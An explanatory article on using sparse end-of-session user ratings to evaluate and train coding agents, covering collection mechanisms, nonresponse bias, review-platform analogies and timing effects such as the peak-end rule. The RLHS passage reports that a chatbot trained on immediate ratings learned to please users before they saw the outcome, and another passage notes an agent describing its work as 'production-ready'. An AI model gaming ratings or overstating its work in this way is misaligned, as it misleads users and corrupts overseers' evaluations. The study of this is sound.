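# Sparse end-of-session user ratings as a signal for evaluating and training coding agents

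## What is an end-of-session rating, and how do coding agents collect it?

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to read files, edit code and run commands in a software project, often taking many steps between one user message and the next. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenHands. The companies that build these agents want to know whether a new version serves users better than the old one, and benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) answer this only in part. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2026) points out that most benchmarks assume the agent completes a well-specified task with no user involved. Some companies therefore also ask users for an end-of-session rating, which a user gives by clicking on stars, a thumb or a short scale that appears on the screen. Most users carry on working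 without responding.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to add a login page to a small web application. The agent writes the code, starts the server, reports that everything works and stops. The developer finds that the logout button does nothing and complains. The agent fixes the button and stops again. Five empty stars appear below its last message, and the developer clicks the fourth. The whole conversation, including the agent's actions, is one session. It has two work segments, each running from a user request until the agent stops and hands back control. The click alone doesn't show whether the developer was rating the repaired button, the login page or the half hour in between.

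### Where the stars and thumbs appear

In OpenHands, the developer in the example would have seen the stars twice. Chen and colleagues, who studied about 36,000 sessions on its web platform, placed a five-star scale in the chat window after every work segment, when the agent's status changes from running to stopped. They liken this to rating a ride once it is over, because the user judges one specific task that has just finished. They also wanted the request to appear when the agent judged its work complete. As a result, the agent's closing summary appears directly above the stars. In their screenshot, an agent has built a login system and describes it there as thoroughly tested and "production-ready".

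When a user rates several segments of a session, Chen and colleagues average the ratings, so four stars and one star give a session rating of 2.5. If a user rates only one of eight segments, that rating becomes the session rating. Users therefore never had to judge a session as a whole.

Claude Code surveys users about the session with the question "How is Claude doing?", according to Anthropic's monitoring documentation. The survey appears at random in eligible sessions, with a probability between 0 and 1 set by `feedbackSurveyRate`. If that setting is unset, Anthropic sets the rate remotely. Customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Agent Platform or Microsoft Foundry receive no remote configuration, so their default rate is 0.005, or one in 200 eligible sessions. Claude Code logs one event when the survey appears and another when the user responds, with a shared identifier,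 so an ignored survey is recorded as an appearance without a response. It logs a third kind of event when a separate prompt appears about the transcript, the full record of the session.

Cider Chat, the assistant in Google's internal code editor, uses buttons instead of a survey. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) describes a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down on every reply, which users have to remember to press. Each rating applies to a specific reply, but many replies explain an error or discuss an idea, and a rating on one of those reveals little about how the programming task turned out.

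The coding agent Cline logs a thumbs up or down for a task, according to its published event list. Codex users can send logs to the maintainers with the `/feedback` command, which OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI* recommends for reporting issues and sharing diagnostics. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Feature Request*, a user asked for thumbs in Codex, which weakly suggests that the user had found none. Because users start the `/feedback` command themselves, it will mostly bring in reports of problems, and there is no count of prompts from which to calculate a response rate.

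Employers on Anthropic's Enterprise plans can also run their own short survey in Claude Code, which each user sees once. The answers go to the employer, and administrators can export them with each respondent's email address, according to Anthropic's *Create surveys for your organization*. Unlike an anonymous star rating, the survey covers a person's general experience, mostly in free text, and employees may well answer with their employer in mind.

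### What a click hands over

Feedback channels can differ greatly in how much a rating discloses. Anthropic does not train on inputs and outputs from its commercial products by default, but when a customer gives feedback through the thumbs button, it stores the entire related conversation and may use it for training. It also stores the whole conversation when a user on a consumer plan presses a thumbs button. The session survey in Claude Code is a separate channel, and the question about the transcript appears in its own prompt. A developer working on an employer's confidential code therefore has a good reason not to press a thumbs button, regardless of the reply.

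GitHub may train its models on thumbs ratings from users of its assistant Copilot on the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans, and on the outputs they accept or modify, unless they opt out. It excludes the Business and Enterprise plans, so developers whose employers bought the licence don't contribute this feedback. GitHub has also trained on data from employees of its parent company, Microsoft, and reports that users accepted more suggestions in several languages afterwards.

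All users in the OpenHands study had opted in to the collection and analysis of statistical data. Chen and colleagues keep the raw code contexts private and plan to release only anonymised features of each session, which limits what outsiders can check about any single rating.

### From all sessions to the few with a rating

Only some sessions yield a rating that a company can study. Sessions drop out for several different reasons, and those reasons matter more than how many drop out.

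| Step | Who drops out | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions to eligible sessions | Sessions with the survey or data collection switched off; sessions that the company's own rules exclude | User, employer and company |
| Eligible sessions to prompts shown | Sessions that lose the random draw | Company |
| Prompts shown to answers given | Users who ignore or dismiss the prompt | User |
| Answers given to transcripts shared | Users who rate but keep the session private | User, if there is a separate request |

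Whole groups of users can drop out at the first step. A Claude Code user can set the survey rate to 0, or turn the survey off for one session with an environment variable. The rate can also be set in a settings file that a project's developers share, or in settings that an organisation imposes on its staff, so one administrator can remove a thousand developers from the ratings without any of them choosing to leave. If the strict companies that do this also have unusual code, the ratings will miss that kind of work.

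The random draw at the second step does no such harm. It doesn't depend on how the session went, so the selected sessions differ from the rest only by chance. OpenHands has no draw, because every work segment ends with a rating prompt. It can still miss users at this step, because someone who gives up and closes the browser while the agent is running never sees the prompt.

Analysts sometimes narrow the sample further. Nam and colleagues randomly selected 372 users from those who had made more than ten requests to Cider Chat in nine weeks, to filter out people who were just trying it. That is sensible for studying regular use, but it also excludes developers who quit after a few bad answers.

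### Notation for missing ratings

X is everything recorded about a session: the messages, the agent's actions, the length, and the model used. Y is the rating the user would give if they answered. R is 1 if the user gives a rating and 0 otherwise. The company has X for many sessions but has Y only for those with R = 1.

Explicit feedback, which supplies Y, is a judgement that the user gives on request or by pressing a rating button. Implicit feedback, which is part of X, is behaviour that suggests how satisfied the user was, such as keeping the code, reverting it or sending an annoyed message. An organisation that collects Claude Code's telemetry can see accepted and rejected edits, commits (saved versions of the code) and pull requests (proposals to merge it), and can use the session ID to match them to a survey answer.

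Implicit feedback can also be misleading. Claude Code logs an edit as accepted whether a user approves it or a standing permission allows it automatically. The log records the source of each decision, and analysts who ignore the source will mistake automatic approvals for signs of user satisfaction. Chen and colleagues excluded signals such as reading time and editing behaviour from their ratings, citing earlier research in which these did not consistently reflect satisfaction.

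The response rate, P(R = 1), is the share of cases that yield a rating, and it means little unless we know what counts as a case. In the Cider Chat data, the same clicks cover 0.6 percent of turns and 2 percent of conversations.

A response rate is an average over all cases. The propensity is the probability that one given session receives a rating, and it can differ from session to session:

π(X, Y) = P(R = 1 | X, Y)

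For a survey like Claude Code's it is a product of three factors, one for each of the first three steps in the table:

π(X, Y) = e(X, Y) · d · a(X, Y)

Here e is the probability that the session is eligible, d the probability that an eligible session shows the survey, and a the probability that the user answers once it is on the screen. Only d has no X or Y behind it, as long as the company uses one rate for everybody. The average of the ratings that arrive is then

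E[Y | R = 1] = E[Y · π(X, Y)] / E[π(X, Y)]

and d, which stands above and below the line, cancels.

Suppose, for example, that every session is eligible for the survey, and that users would give half of them five stars and the other half two, for a true average of 3.5. If satisfied users answer 2 percent of the prompts they see and dissatisfied users answer 6 percent, then two of every eight ratings are fives and six are twos, and the average is 2.75. If the two response rates were swapped, it would be 4.25. Showing the survey in every second session instead of every two-hundredth would collect a hundred times as many ratings and reduce the random error, but it wouldn't correct the distortion caused by the different response rates.

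How far anyone can repair such a distortion depends on why ratings are missing. They are missing at random (MAR) if the propensity depends only on recorded facts:

P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1 | X)

Despite its name, missing at random (MAR) allows response rates to vary widely. For example, users who write many messages may rate far more often than users who write few. But among sessions with the same record, pleased and displeased users must rate equally often. The rated sessions in each such group can then stand in for the unrated ones, provided the group has some ratings.

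Ratings are missing not at random (MNAR) if the propensity still depends on Y after X is taken into account. Suppose two sessions have matching logs, each with twelve polite messages, passing tests, and a commit at the end. One user is furious that the agent rewrote a file it should have left alone, and clicks one star. The other is mildly pleased and closes the terminal without leaving a rating. Their opinions determined who responded, but nothing in the logs distinguishes them. If the log also showed that the first user restored the old file, X would include part of the difference between them, and the data would be closer to MAR.

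Analysts cannot tell from the ratings alone which case holds, because they would need Y for the users who gave no rating. They have to make assumptions, some stronger than others. Chen and colleagues fill in missing ratings with a prediction model and use the real ratings to correct its errors. This correction requires that rated and unrated sessions come from the same distribution, which is stricter than MAR because R may depend on neither Y nor X. The requirement would be met if sessions were chosen at random for a prompt and everyone who saw the prompt answered.

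### The rating, the satisfaction and the work

The rating Y is a click on a scale, which captures only part of the user's satisfaction. With a thumbs-up/thumbs-down scale, for example, a delighted user and a mildly satisfied one give the same rating. The wording of the question also matters. When asked to "rate the agent's performance", one user will score the code, another the speed, and a third the agent's politeness.

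A rating reflects the quality of the work even less directly, meaning whether the code does what the user needed, safely, and whether others can maintain it. Nam and colleagues describe this as a limit of any evaluation based on feedback, since a user can be frustrated by a correct answer they do not understand or satisfied with a plausible one that is subtly wrong. In the login example, the agent might have stored all passwords in plain text. The developer, pleased that the page works, would give five stars, which accurately reflects their satisfaction but not the quality of the work. Conversely, an impatient user might mark an agent down for admitting that a test still fails.

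Missing ratings and mistaken ratings therefore need different remedies. Every correction for missing ratings estimates what the average Y would have been if all users had answered. A perfect correction would give the average opinion of everyone who used the agent, including users who have not yet noticed the passwords.

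## Who gives ratings, and how do their sessions differ from the rest?

Chen and colleagues obtained ratings for 1,747 of more than 36,000 OpenHands sessions, or about one in twenty, with an average of 4.07 out of 5 stars. Around 15,000 people took part, most of them fixing bugs or writing programs from scratch, and the median session contained 10 user messages. Nearly 1,000 users, or about one in fifteen, rated at least one session.

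A small group may have supplied a large part of the ratings. Chen and colleagues report that 12.75 percent of users rated more than one session, and that most of these rated just two. This must be a share of the people who gave ratings, because 12.75 percent of all 15,000 users would be more people than ever rated a session. With 1,000 raters, about 870 would have rated one session each, leaving about 875 sessions for fewer than 130 people. Since more than half of those people rated only two sessions, the remaining sixty or so would account for over two-fifths of the total. This is an inference from rounded figures, and it fails if one of the counts refers to work segments instead of sessions. If it holds, the 1,747 ratings represent fewer than 1,747 independent opinions, because each of those sixty people applied their own standards to about a dozen sessions on average.

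### Longer sessions get more ratings

Chen and colleagues compared rated and unrated sessions on 15 features: the number of user messages, their tone, the kind of task, seven possible failures by the agent (such as skipping tests or misunderstanding the request) and five actions in git, the tool programmers use to record and share versions of their code.

Their measure of difference is the rank-biserial correlation. Pick one rated and one unrated session at random and compare them on some feature X. The measure is the probability that the rated session has the higher value, minus the probability that it has the lower one:

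r = P(X_rated > X_unrated) − P(X_rated < X_unrated)

The effect size is 0 if neither group tends to have higher values, and 1 if every rated session has a higher value than every unrated one. For the number of user messages, it was 0.32. If we pair each rated session with each unrated one and exclude ties, the rated session has more messages in 66 percent of pairs. For all the other features, the effect size was around 0.1 or less, which Chen and colleagues describe as small or negligible.

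A "small" difference here can still matter. When a feature is either present or absent, the measure is the difference between two percentages. A value of 0.1 could mean that the agent left the work unfinished in 50 percent of rated sessions and 40 percent of unrated ones. Anyone choosing between two agents would care about a ten-point difference in that failure rate.

Chen and colleagues infer from the message counts that ratings tend to come from more talkative or engaged users. Another possible explanation is that longer sessions have more work segments, which give users more chances to rate. If every user had a 1 percent chance of answering each rating prompt, a session with 2 segments would have a 2 percent chance of receiving a rating, and a session with 20 segments an 18 percent chance. Rated sessions would then be longer on average even if all users were equally talkative. An analyst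 who knows the number of prompts can correct for this, but talkative users may also have different standards, which logs don't record.

It isn't clear whether the extra long sessions raise or lower the average rating. Chen and colleagues read 20 low-rated sessions and found users growing frustrated over many turns as they tried to recover from failed tests, missing dependencies and similar errors. But a session can also be long because the user likes the results and keeps asking for more.

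### Why similar logs don't settle the matter

From the similarity of the other features, Chen and colleagues conclude that silent users probably run into similar problems. That is a reasonable guess about the problems, but it says much less about the ratings. Their comparison asks whether the recorded facts X have the same distribution in both groups:

P(X | R = 1) = P(X | R = 0)

MAR is instead a condition on the ratings of sessions with the same record:

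P(Y | X, R = 1) = P(Y | X, R = 0)

Neither equation implies the other. Suppose half of users are pleased, regardless of what their logs look like, and pleased users rate twice as often as displeased ones. Rated and unrated sessions would then match on all 15 features, but two-thirds of the ratings would come from pleased users.

The real features carry some information about satisfaction, but not much. The best model that Chen and colleagues trained on them made predictions that correlated with the actual ratings at 0.29, which, squared, is about 8 percent of the variation in ratings. Most of the difference between a two-star session and a five-star one therefore lies outside the 15 features, and comparing sessions on those features would miss it.

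Chen and colleagues' method for detecting the agent's failures also misses those that don't show up in the user's messages. They gave a language model these messages and asked whether they contained evidence of each failure. If a user finds a broken login page and closes the browser without commenting, the session counts as free of failures. Rated and unrated sessions therefore look similar partly because their users complained at similar rates, which could hide a group of silent users who had worse results.

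### Developers who complain in words

Nam and colleagues looked for developers' opinions in their ordinary messages to the assistant. They studied about 6,300 conversations between 372 Google developers and Cider Chat, containing about 36,000 developer messages, or turns. About 200 turns (0.6 percent), in about 120 conversations, had a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating.

A developer who writes that the last answer did not handle an empty value is giving a new instruction and also judging that answer. Nam and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, grade each message on a five-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive, and treated the grade as a judgment of the previous reply. They excluded the opening message of each conversation, which has no reply before it, leaving about 83 percent of turns to grade. The model often mistook pasted error messages for negative remarks,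 so for each message with a negative grade, they used a second prompt to extract the developer's own words and had the model grade only those.

The method labeled about 7 percent of all turns negative, 1 percent positive and 75 percent neutral. The roughly 8 percent that expressed an opinion were more than 13 times as many as received a thumbs rating.

It is harder to establish whether developers would have expressed the same opinions with a thumb, because only 32 turns had both a thumb and a grade other than neutral. On those turns, the two signals agreed more often than chance would explain (χ² = 7.98, p < 0.01). The correlation was about 0.5, but with so few cases the true value could easily be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.7. Developers didn't press a thumb on about 99 percent of the roughly 2,900 turns that contained a detectable feeling.

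Two of the researchers also labelled 50 turns from each category by hand. Their labels agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.72 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). The model's grade matched their final label in 85 percent of the negative cases, 75 percent of the neutral ones and 69 percent of the positive ones. Neutral grades cover three-quarters of all turns, so if a quarter of them are wrong, the model missed an opinion in nearly 19 percent of all turns, more than twice as many as it found.

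Nam and colleagues then tested whether the grades were related to continued use. They averaged each developer's grades over four weeks and checked whether that developer used Cider Chat at all in the next four. The correlation was 0.15, so the grades account for only about 2 percent of the variation in who came back. Developers who didn't return had more negative averages, as one would expect if bad experiences drive people away. But developers also stop using a tool because a project ends or a better tool appears, and Nam and colleagues don't claim to have shown a cause.

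### Negative remarks and positive stars

In Cider Chat, negative remarks outnumber positive ones by seven to one, while OpenHands star ratings average more than four out of five. This difference doesn't show that the Google developers using Cider Chat were less happy than OpenHands users.

Nam and colleagues suggest that developers need to clarify or correct a reply to get a better one, while praise often doesn't help them do that. Clicking one star, by contrast, doesn't fix the reply, so an annoyed developer has more reason to write a message than to leave a rating, while a satisfied developer can click four stars without typing anything.

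The two measures also count different things, since sentiment is scored for each message and a rating covers the whole session. If a developer corrects an agent three times over a date format, then clicks four stars when the fourth attempt works, the log contains three negative messages and one positive rating, all sincere. In Cider Chat, conversations with negative sentiment lasted about 10 turns, compared with 6 for positive and 4 for neutral ones. Trouble therefore produces more messages in which to be negative, and counting by turn gives these conversations extra weight.

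An average rating of 4.07 does not necessarily mean that users were satisfied. On Uber and Lyft, anything below five stars counts as bad feedback, and developers who use those services may give four stars when they are disappointed.

### What buyers and guests keep to themselves

Researchers who study online markets have better evidence about users who don't leave ratings, because some of these researchers could run experiments or observe unpublished opinions.

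Amazon ratings typically follow a J-shaped distribution, with many five-star ratings, fewer one-star ratings and fewer still in between. Hu, Pavlou and Zhang (2007), in *Why do Online Product Reviews have a J-shaped Distribution?*, found this pattern in about 4.25 million reviews of books, DVDs and videos. To see what happens when nearly everyone answers, they asked 66 students to listen to a music CD and rate it. The 60 who did gave it an average of 3.12 stars, against 3.54 on Amazon for the same CD. Only 3 percent of the students gave it five stars, compared with almost half of the Amazon reviews, and 7 percent gave it one star, compared with 17 percent on Amazon.

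Hu and colleagues explain the difference by suggesting that people buy what they expect to like, and that buyers with strong feelings are more likely to write a review than buyers with moderate ones. The experiment can't separate these two effects because the students hadn't chosen to buy the CD, and a single CD is weak evidence about products in general. *What Drives Extremity Bias in Online Reviews?* (Brandes, Godes and Mayzlin, 2019) proposes instead that people with moderate experiences drop out of the pool of possible reviewers faster than people with extreme ones.

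On eBay the ratings were even more lopsided, with 99 percent positive. Dellarocas and Wood (2006), in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, tried to work out how many buyers had really been satisfied, using 51,062 auctions of rare coins from 2002. Buyer and seller could each rate the other as positive, neutral or negative, or stay silent, which makes sixteen possible combinations. Dellarocas and Wood assumed that traders either reported their experience honestly or said nothing. The share of auctions with two positive ratings is then

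F₊₊ = π · ρ_b · ρ_s

where π is the share of auctions that left both sides satisfied, and ρ_b and ρ_s are the probabilities that a satisfied buyer and a satisfied seller say so. The other combinations, including those with one or two silent traders, supply similar equations. The sixteen equations contain fifteen unknowns, and Dellarocas and Wood found the values that best fitted the data. For buyers, their simpler model gives these results:

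| Buyer's experience | Buyers per 1,000 | Probability of rating | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 815 | 82.4% | 672 |
| Mildly dissatisfied | 174 | 1.7% | 3 |
| Very dissatisfied | 11 | 41.1% | 5 |

Almost one buyer in five was dissatisfied, but 99 percent of the ratings are positive because mildly dissatisfied buyers almost never left ratings. A more detailed model, which also used the timing of the ratings, estimated that 78.9 percent of buyers were satisfied. The figure for very dissatisfied buyers is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval of 22 to 77 percent. The estimates also assume that buyers rated honestly, which is false if some disappointed buyers left positive ratings to avoid conflict.

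Some buyers stayed silent because sellers could rate them in return. When a seller had already posted a positive rating, and so could no longer retaliate, very dissatisfied buyers were about 2.5 times as likely to report their experience, while mildly dissatisfied buyers were only about a third as likely, apparently to reciprocate the positive rating.

In later work on eBay, Nosko and Tadelis (2015) found a similar skew: the median seller had 100 percent positive ratings, and a seller at the tenth percentile had 98.21 percent. In *Learning from Online Ratings*, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024) draw on Nosko and Tadelis's finding that buyers are less willing to leave a rating after a bad experience. They also model buyers as more likely to share an experience that taught them something about the seller's quality.

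*More Reviews May Not Help* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2021) analyses an experiment in which Airbnb tested paying guests for reviews. The experiment ran from 2014 to 2016 and covered about 650,000 listings that had no reviews. If a guest hadn't reviewed such a listing within about eight or nine days of leaving, Airbnb sent a reminder. For a random half of the listings, the reminder also offered a $25 coupon for a review.

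The coupon raised the share of guests who wrote a review from 24.17 to 37.01 percent, and the average rating fell from 4.48 to 4.41. If the guests who would have reviewed anyway gave the same ratings with the coupon, the additional reviews averaged about 4.28. Slightly under half of those were five-star reviews and more than a third were four-star, so the coupon mostly brought in reviews from guests whose stay had been fairly good.

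Even with the coupon, more than six in ten Airbnb guests left no review. Their trips cost more than the reviewed trips and more often led to a customer service complaint. The guests who stayed silent therefore included many of those with the most to complain about, which a company could miss if its average rating barely moved when its response rate rose by half.

*Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions* (Karaman, 2021) compares hotel guests' public reviews with their private opinions. A hotel group surveyed its guests about their satisfaction, then invited a random selection of those who answered to write a public review. Without an invitation, guests with extreme opinions were the most likely to write one, especially the very dissatisfied. Invitations made all guests more likely to write a review, but had the largest effect on those with moderate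 opinions. This brought the distribution of public ratings closer to that of the private ones, although extreme opinions were still overrepresented.

Public reviews overstated average satisfaction by the same amount with and without an invitation. Reviews can overstate satisfaction even when very dissatisfied guests are the most likely to write, because there may be few of them. Suppose that out of 1,000 guests, 500 would give five stars, 480 four stars and 20 one star, for an average of 4.44. If 6 percent of the first group write a review, 2.5 percent of the second and 10 percent of the third, the hotel gets 30 fives, 12 fours and 2 ones. The average rises to 4.55 because the reviews lose far more fours than ones. Karaman's benchmark is also incomplete, because it leaves out guests who ignored the satisfaction survey.

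### Which of these habits developers share

Developers have no obvious reason to fear retaliation from a coding agent. It doesn't publish ratings of them, so they also have no favour to return. *Engineering Trust* (2012), on the redesign of eBay's feedback system, argues that reciprocity helps to get satisfactory trades reported, and that removing it risked an excess of negative reports. The 99 percent on eBay is therefore a poor guide to how far the OpenHands average might be inflated. Dellarocas and Wood's method can't be used here either, because it needs ratings from both sides.

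Two other influences on public reviews are probably weak here too. Karaman found that hotel guests adjusted their ratings towards the displayed average, but the OpenHands prompt shows only five empty stars. Dellarocas and Wood found that buyers were more willing to rate sellers with little feedback, perhaps because they wanted to help new sellers or warn other buyers. Ratings in a coding tool go to the company and don't help other developers choose, so users have one less reason to give them.

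The tendency of people with moderate opinions to stay silent is much more likely to carry over to developers. A developer whose agent did roughly what it should has little to report and other work to do. The effect should be weaker for star ratings, because clicking a star takes less effort than writing a review, and weaker still when users are asked for a rating. OpenHands users, who see a prompt, are closer to the hotel guests Karaman invited to write reviews. Cider Chat's users are more like the guests who wrote unprompted, so more of their ratings should reflect extreme opinions. Nobody has tested this on developers by comparing their ratings with their private opinions, as Karaman did for hotel guests.

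Developers, like Airbnb guests, are probably also less likely to leave a rating after a bad experience, though the reasons differ. An Airbnb guest with a serious problem could complain to customer service, while a developer can complain to the agent, which may then fix the problem. After complaining, either may feel that a rating would add nothing. Karaman also found that when the hotel group invited reviews on its own website, the number of one-star reviews on TripAdvisor fell, so unhappy customers seem to move between channels. A company that looks only at ratings can therefore miss a developer who has already filed a bug report.

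Self-selection before the first session depends on how people came to use the agent. Those who try OpenHands by choice presumably expect it to help, much as Amazon's customers expect to like a CD they buy. This doesn't distort the average rating among current users, but it makes that average a poor predictor of how developers in general would rate the agent. If an employer then requires all its staff to use the agent, the ratings could fall even though the agent hasn't changed.

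The motive that Hui and colleagues describe would also affect when ratings arrive. A developer who has used the same agent for months already knows what it can do and learns nothing new from an ordinary session. A new model might surprise them and lead them to leave a rating. Most OpenHands raters rated only once, which fits this idea but is weak support for it, because the average user had only two or three sessions to rate.

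## What does the moment of asking do to the rating?

A user's opinion of a session can change long after the session ends, so let Y_t be the rating a user would give at time t. If every user answered a prompt at the end of the session, a company would know the average of Y_end exactly, but the average a month later could still be quite different because users would have different evidence by then.

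| Moment of asking | What the user has seen | What the user can't know yet |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-session, while the agent runs | The plan, the speed, some half-finished edits | Whether the agent will finish |
| After a work segment | The agent's summary, perhaps a quick trial | Whether the next request will undo the work |
| End of the session | The final code and the effort it took | Faults that no test or trial has hit |
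| A day later | The code running on a few more cases | A reviewer's objections |
| After code review | A second reader's opinion | How the code copes with real customers |
| After weeks in production | Real failures and the cost of repairs | Rare faults, and which ones colleagues introduced since |

Users who are asked later have more evidence to judge by, but they remember the session less well. *Does network quality matter?* (2018), a field study of mobile phone users, notes that people who evaluate a service months afterwards rely less on remembered moments and more on general memory. A developer who rates an April session in June may therefore be rating the agent's reputation rather than that session.

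### A fault that surfaces after the five stars

Early in April, a developer at a subscription business asks an agent for a program that charges customers every month on the day they signed up. The agent writes it, tests it on a customer who joined on the 10th, and reports success. The developer tries two more customers, sees correct charges, and gives five stars. A colleague reviews the code the next day, asks for a clearer variable name, and approves it. On 30 April, the program fails to charge customers who signed up on the 31st, because April has only 30 days. The accountant notices in mid-May, and the developer would now give two stars.

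The company's April figures still count this session as a success. If the developer opens a new session to repair the program, they may angrily give that one a single star, and the low rating would then count against the wrong session. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists the delayed discovery of bugs among the reasons user ratings are noisy.

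The error can also favour one agent over another. Suppose one agent leaves such a fault in 5 percent of sessions and another in 25 percent, and that every user would give five stars at the end of the session but one star after finding a fault. Both agents would average 5.0 at the end of the session, however many ratings were collected, but 4.8 and 4.0 once users had found the faults.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured a shift of this kind with shopping chatbots. Its 200 participants looked for a product with a particular feature, such as 8K resolution, which they could check only by asking the chatbot. They decided whether to buy and immediately rated the service out of five. Buyers then learned whether the product had the feature, and participants rated the service again. Half the participants used a chatbot trained on simulated users' immediate ratings, and half used one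 trained on ratings that simulated users gave after seeing an outcome.

| Chatbot's training | Immediate rating | Rating after the outcome | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| On immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| On ratings after an outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The immediate ratings barely differ, while the later ones are more than a point apart. The first chatbot had learned to please people who did not yet know the outcome, so two ordinary coding agents would probably differ by less. The buyers also learned the truth within minutes, whereas a developer learns it only by coming across the fault.

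### The peak-end rule

According to the peak-end rule, people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its final one. A related finding, duration neglect, is that the length of the experience matters little. Both would affect a rating given at the end of a session, even if the developer had noticed everything the agent did.

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, had 32 students hold one hand in painfully cold 14 °C water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the students did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which was still unpleasant. When asked which trial they would repeat, 22 students chose the longer one, which involved more pain in total but had a milder end. Among the 11 students who had felt little or no relief in the last 30 seconds, only 5 chose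 it.

The same paper describes similar results for short films and for colonoscopies, bowel examinations that lasted between 4 and 69 minutes. The worst and final moments predicted people's overall evaluations well, and duration had no significant effect.

A later randomised trial suggests that the ending has a more modest effect. *Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) studied 682 patients and, for a random half, left the tip of the instrument resting in place for up to three minutes before removing it. This lowered pain in the final minutes from 2.5 to 1.7 out of 10, and patients' rating of their total discomfort from 4.9 to 4.4, a drop of about a fifth of a standard deviation. Total discomfort correlated at 0.56 with average pain, 0.44 with peak pain, 0.33 with final pain, 0.32 with initial pain and only 0.10 with duration. Average pain predicted the rating best,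 and final pain predicted it about as well as initial pain did.

*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) is a meta-analysis of 174 effect sizes. The peak-end measure correlated with overall evaluations at 0.58 (95 percent interval 0.49 to 0.66), so it accounts for about a third of their variation. The average over the whole experience correlated about as strongly. Duration had essentially no effect, which is the more worrying result for anyone who wants ratings to reflect wasted time.

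Suppose a developer's satisfaction is 2 out of 5 while an agent is failing, apart from one moment at 1, and 5 while it is succeeding. A simple version of the peak-end rule predicts a rating halfway between the worst moment and the last:

Y ≈ (worst moment + last moment) / 2

| Session | Average over time | Peak-end prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Fails for an hour, then succeeds for 10 minutes | 2.4 | 3.0 |
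| Fails for 10 minutes, then succeeds for 10 minutes | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Succeeds for 10 minutes, then fails for an hour | 2.4 | 1.5 |

If this prediction is right, an agent that wastes an hour would get the same rating as one that wastes ten minutes, as long as both succeed in the end, but changing the order of events would halve the rating. Redelmeier and colleagues' results suggest that the real effect of order would be smaller.

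Applying these findings to coding sessions is an inference. Unlike the cold-water experience, a coding session leaves code behind, so a developer who gives the ending extra weight may be reporting whether the code works. Kahneman and colleagues also expected duration to matter when an experience lasts much longer than people expect, which would include a five-minute fix that takes an hour.

Research on conversations with machines is more relevant to coding sessions, but its results are mixed. *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2022) found that a successful suggestion in the last turn influenced the overall impression more than earlier turns did. *Session-level Normalization and Click-through Data Enhancement for Session-based Evaluation* (2024) summarises user studies of web search that also found later queries matter more. But *Towards Better Understanding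 of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022) found that giving early turns more weight improved predictions of ratings for whole conversations. Those conversations contained only about three replies each, so they are a poor guide to a session with twenty.

The delay before asking for a rating may matter too. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) cites psychological research in which recent events had more influence when people gave their judgement immediately. The OpenHands prompt appears as soon as the agent stops, so its ratings should reflect the end of the session more than ratings requested by email the next morning would.

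### What four stars mean, and for how long

People use the top of a scale inconsistently. In the conversational search study, users rated conversations from 0 to 4, where 3 meant satisfied and 4 highly satisfied. When three outside raters agreed on a grade, the user had given the same one in 62 percent of cases. Counting the top two grades as one raised this to 91 percent. Users who gave 2 or less tended to describe substantial deficiencies, while those who gave 3 or 4 often just said thanks or suggested small improvements. If developers behave similarly, a company learns more from the difference between three and four stars than from the difference between four and five. A user who already gives five stars also can't give a higher rating if the next version is better.

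The meaning of a star can also change over the years. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) studied a large online marketplace where employers hire and rate freelancers. The share of jobs with a perfect five-star rating rose from 33 to 85 percent in six years. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. Filippas and colleagues estimate from the written comments that lower standards account for more than half of the rise in ratings.

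They trace this to employers' reluctance to harm the freelancer. The marketplace also collected private ratings, which fell while public ratings of the same jobs rose. More than a quarter of the employers who privately said they would definitely not hire the freelancer again gave four or more stars in public. When the marketplace began publishing averages of the private ratings, without revealing who gave each one, the private ratings immediately started to rise, although the tone of written comments changed little.

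A low rating for a coding agent doesn't take work away from a freelancer, and the company usually keeps it private, so this cause of inflation should be weak. It seems more likely that developers become stricter as agents improve, though this is a hypothesis. In January, a developer might give five stars to an agent that fixes a bug after two corrections. By December, the same performance might earn three stars, because a newer agent fixes the bug without corrections and earns five. The average rating of the company's current agent would then stay at five even though the agent has improved. Developers may also give better agents harder tasks, which would hide improvement in the same way.

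A company could measure this drift by keeping an old version in service for a small random share of sessions. If that unchanged version's rating falls, the users or their tasks must have changed. Comparing two versions over the same weeks, as Chen and colleagues did on OpenHands, avoids most of the problem because users bring the same expectations to both.

### Users who leave before the question

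Frustrated users may leave before anyone asks them for a rating. In interviews for *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of feedback to conversational agents, one participant would "abandon the task entirely if it isn't working within 15–20 minutes". Another stopped giving feedback once the AI had got basic things wrong more than twice. An end-of-session prompt would therefore miss some of the worst sessions, and the missing ratings would be MNAR unless the log recorded enough to explain why these users left. In the earlier formula, abandonment lowers e, the probability that a session is eligible for a rating, and lowers it most where Y is low.

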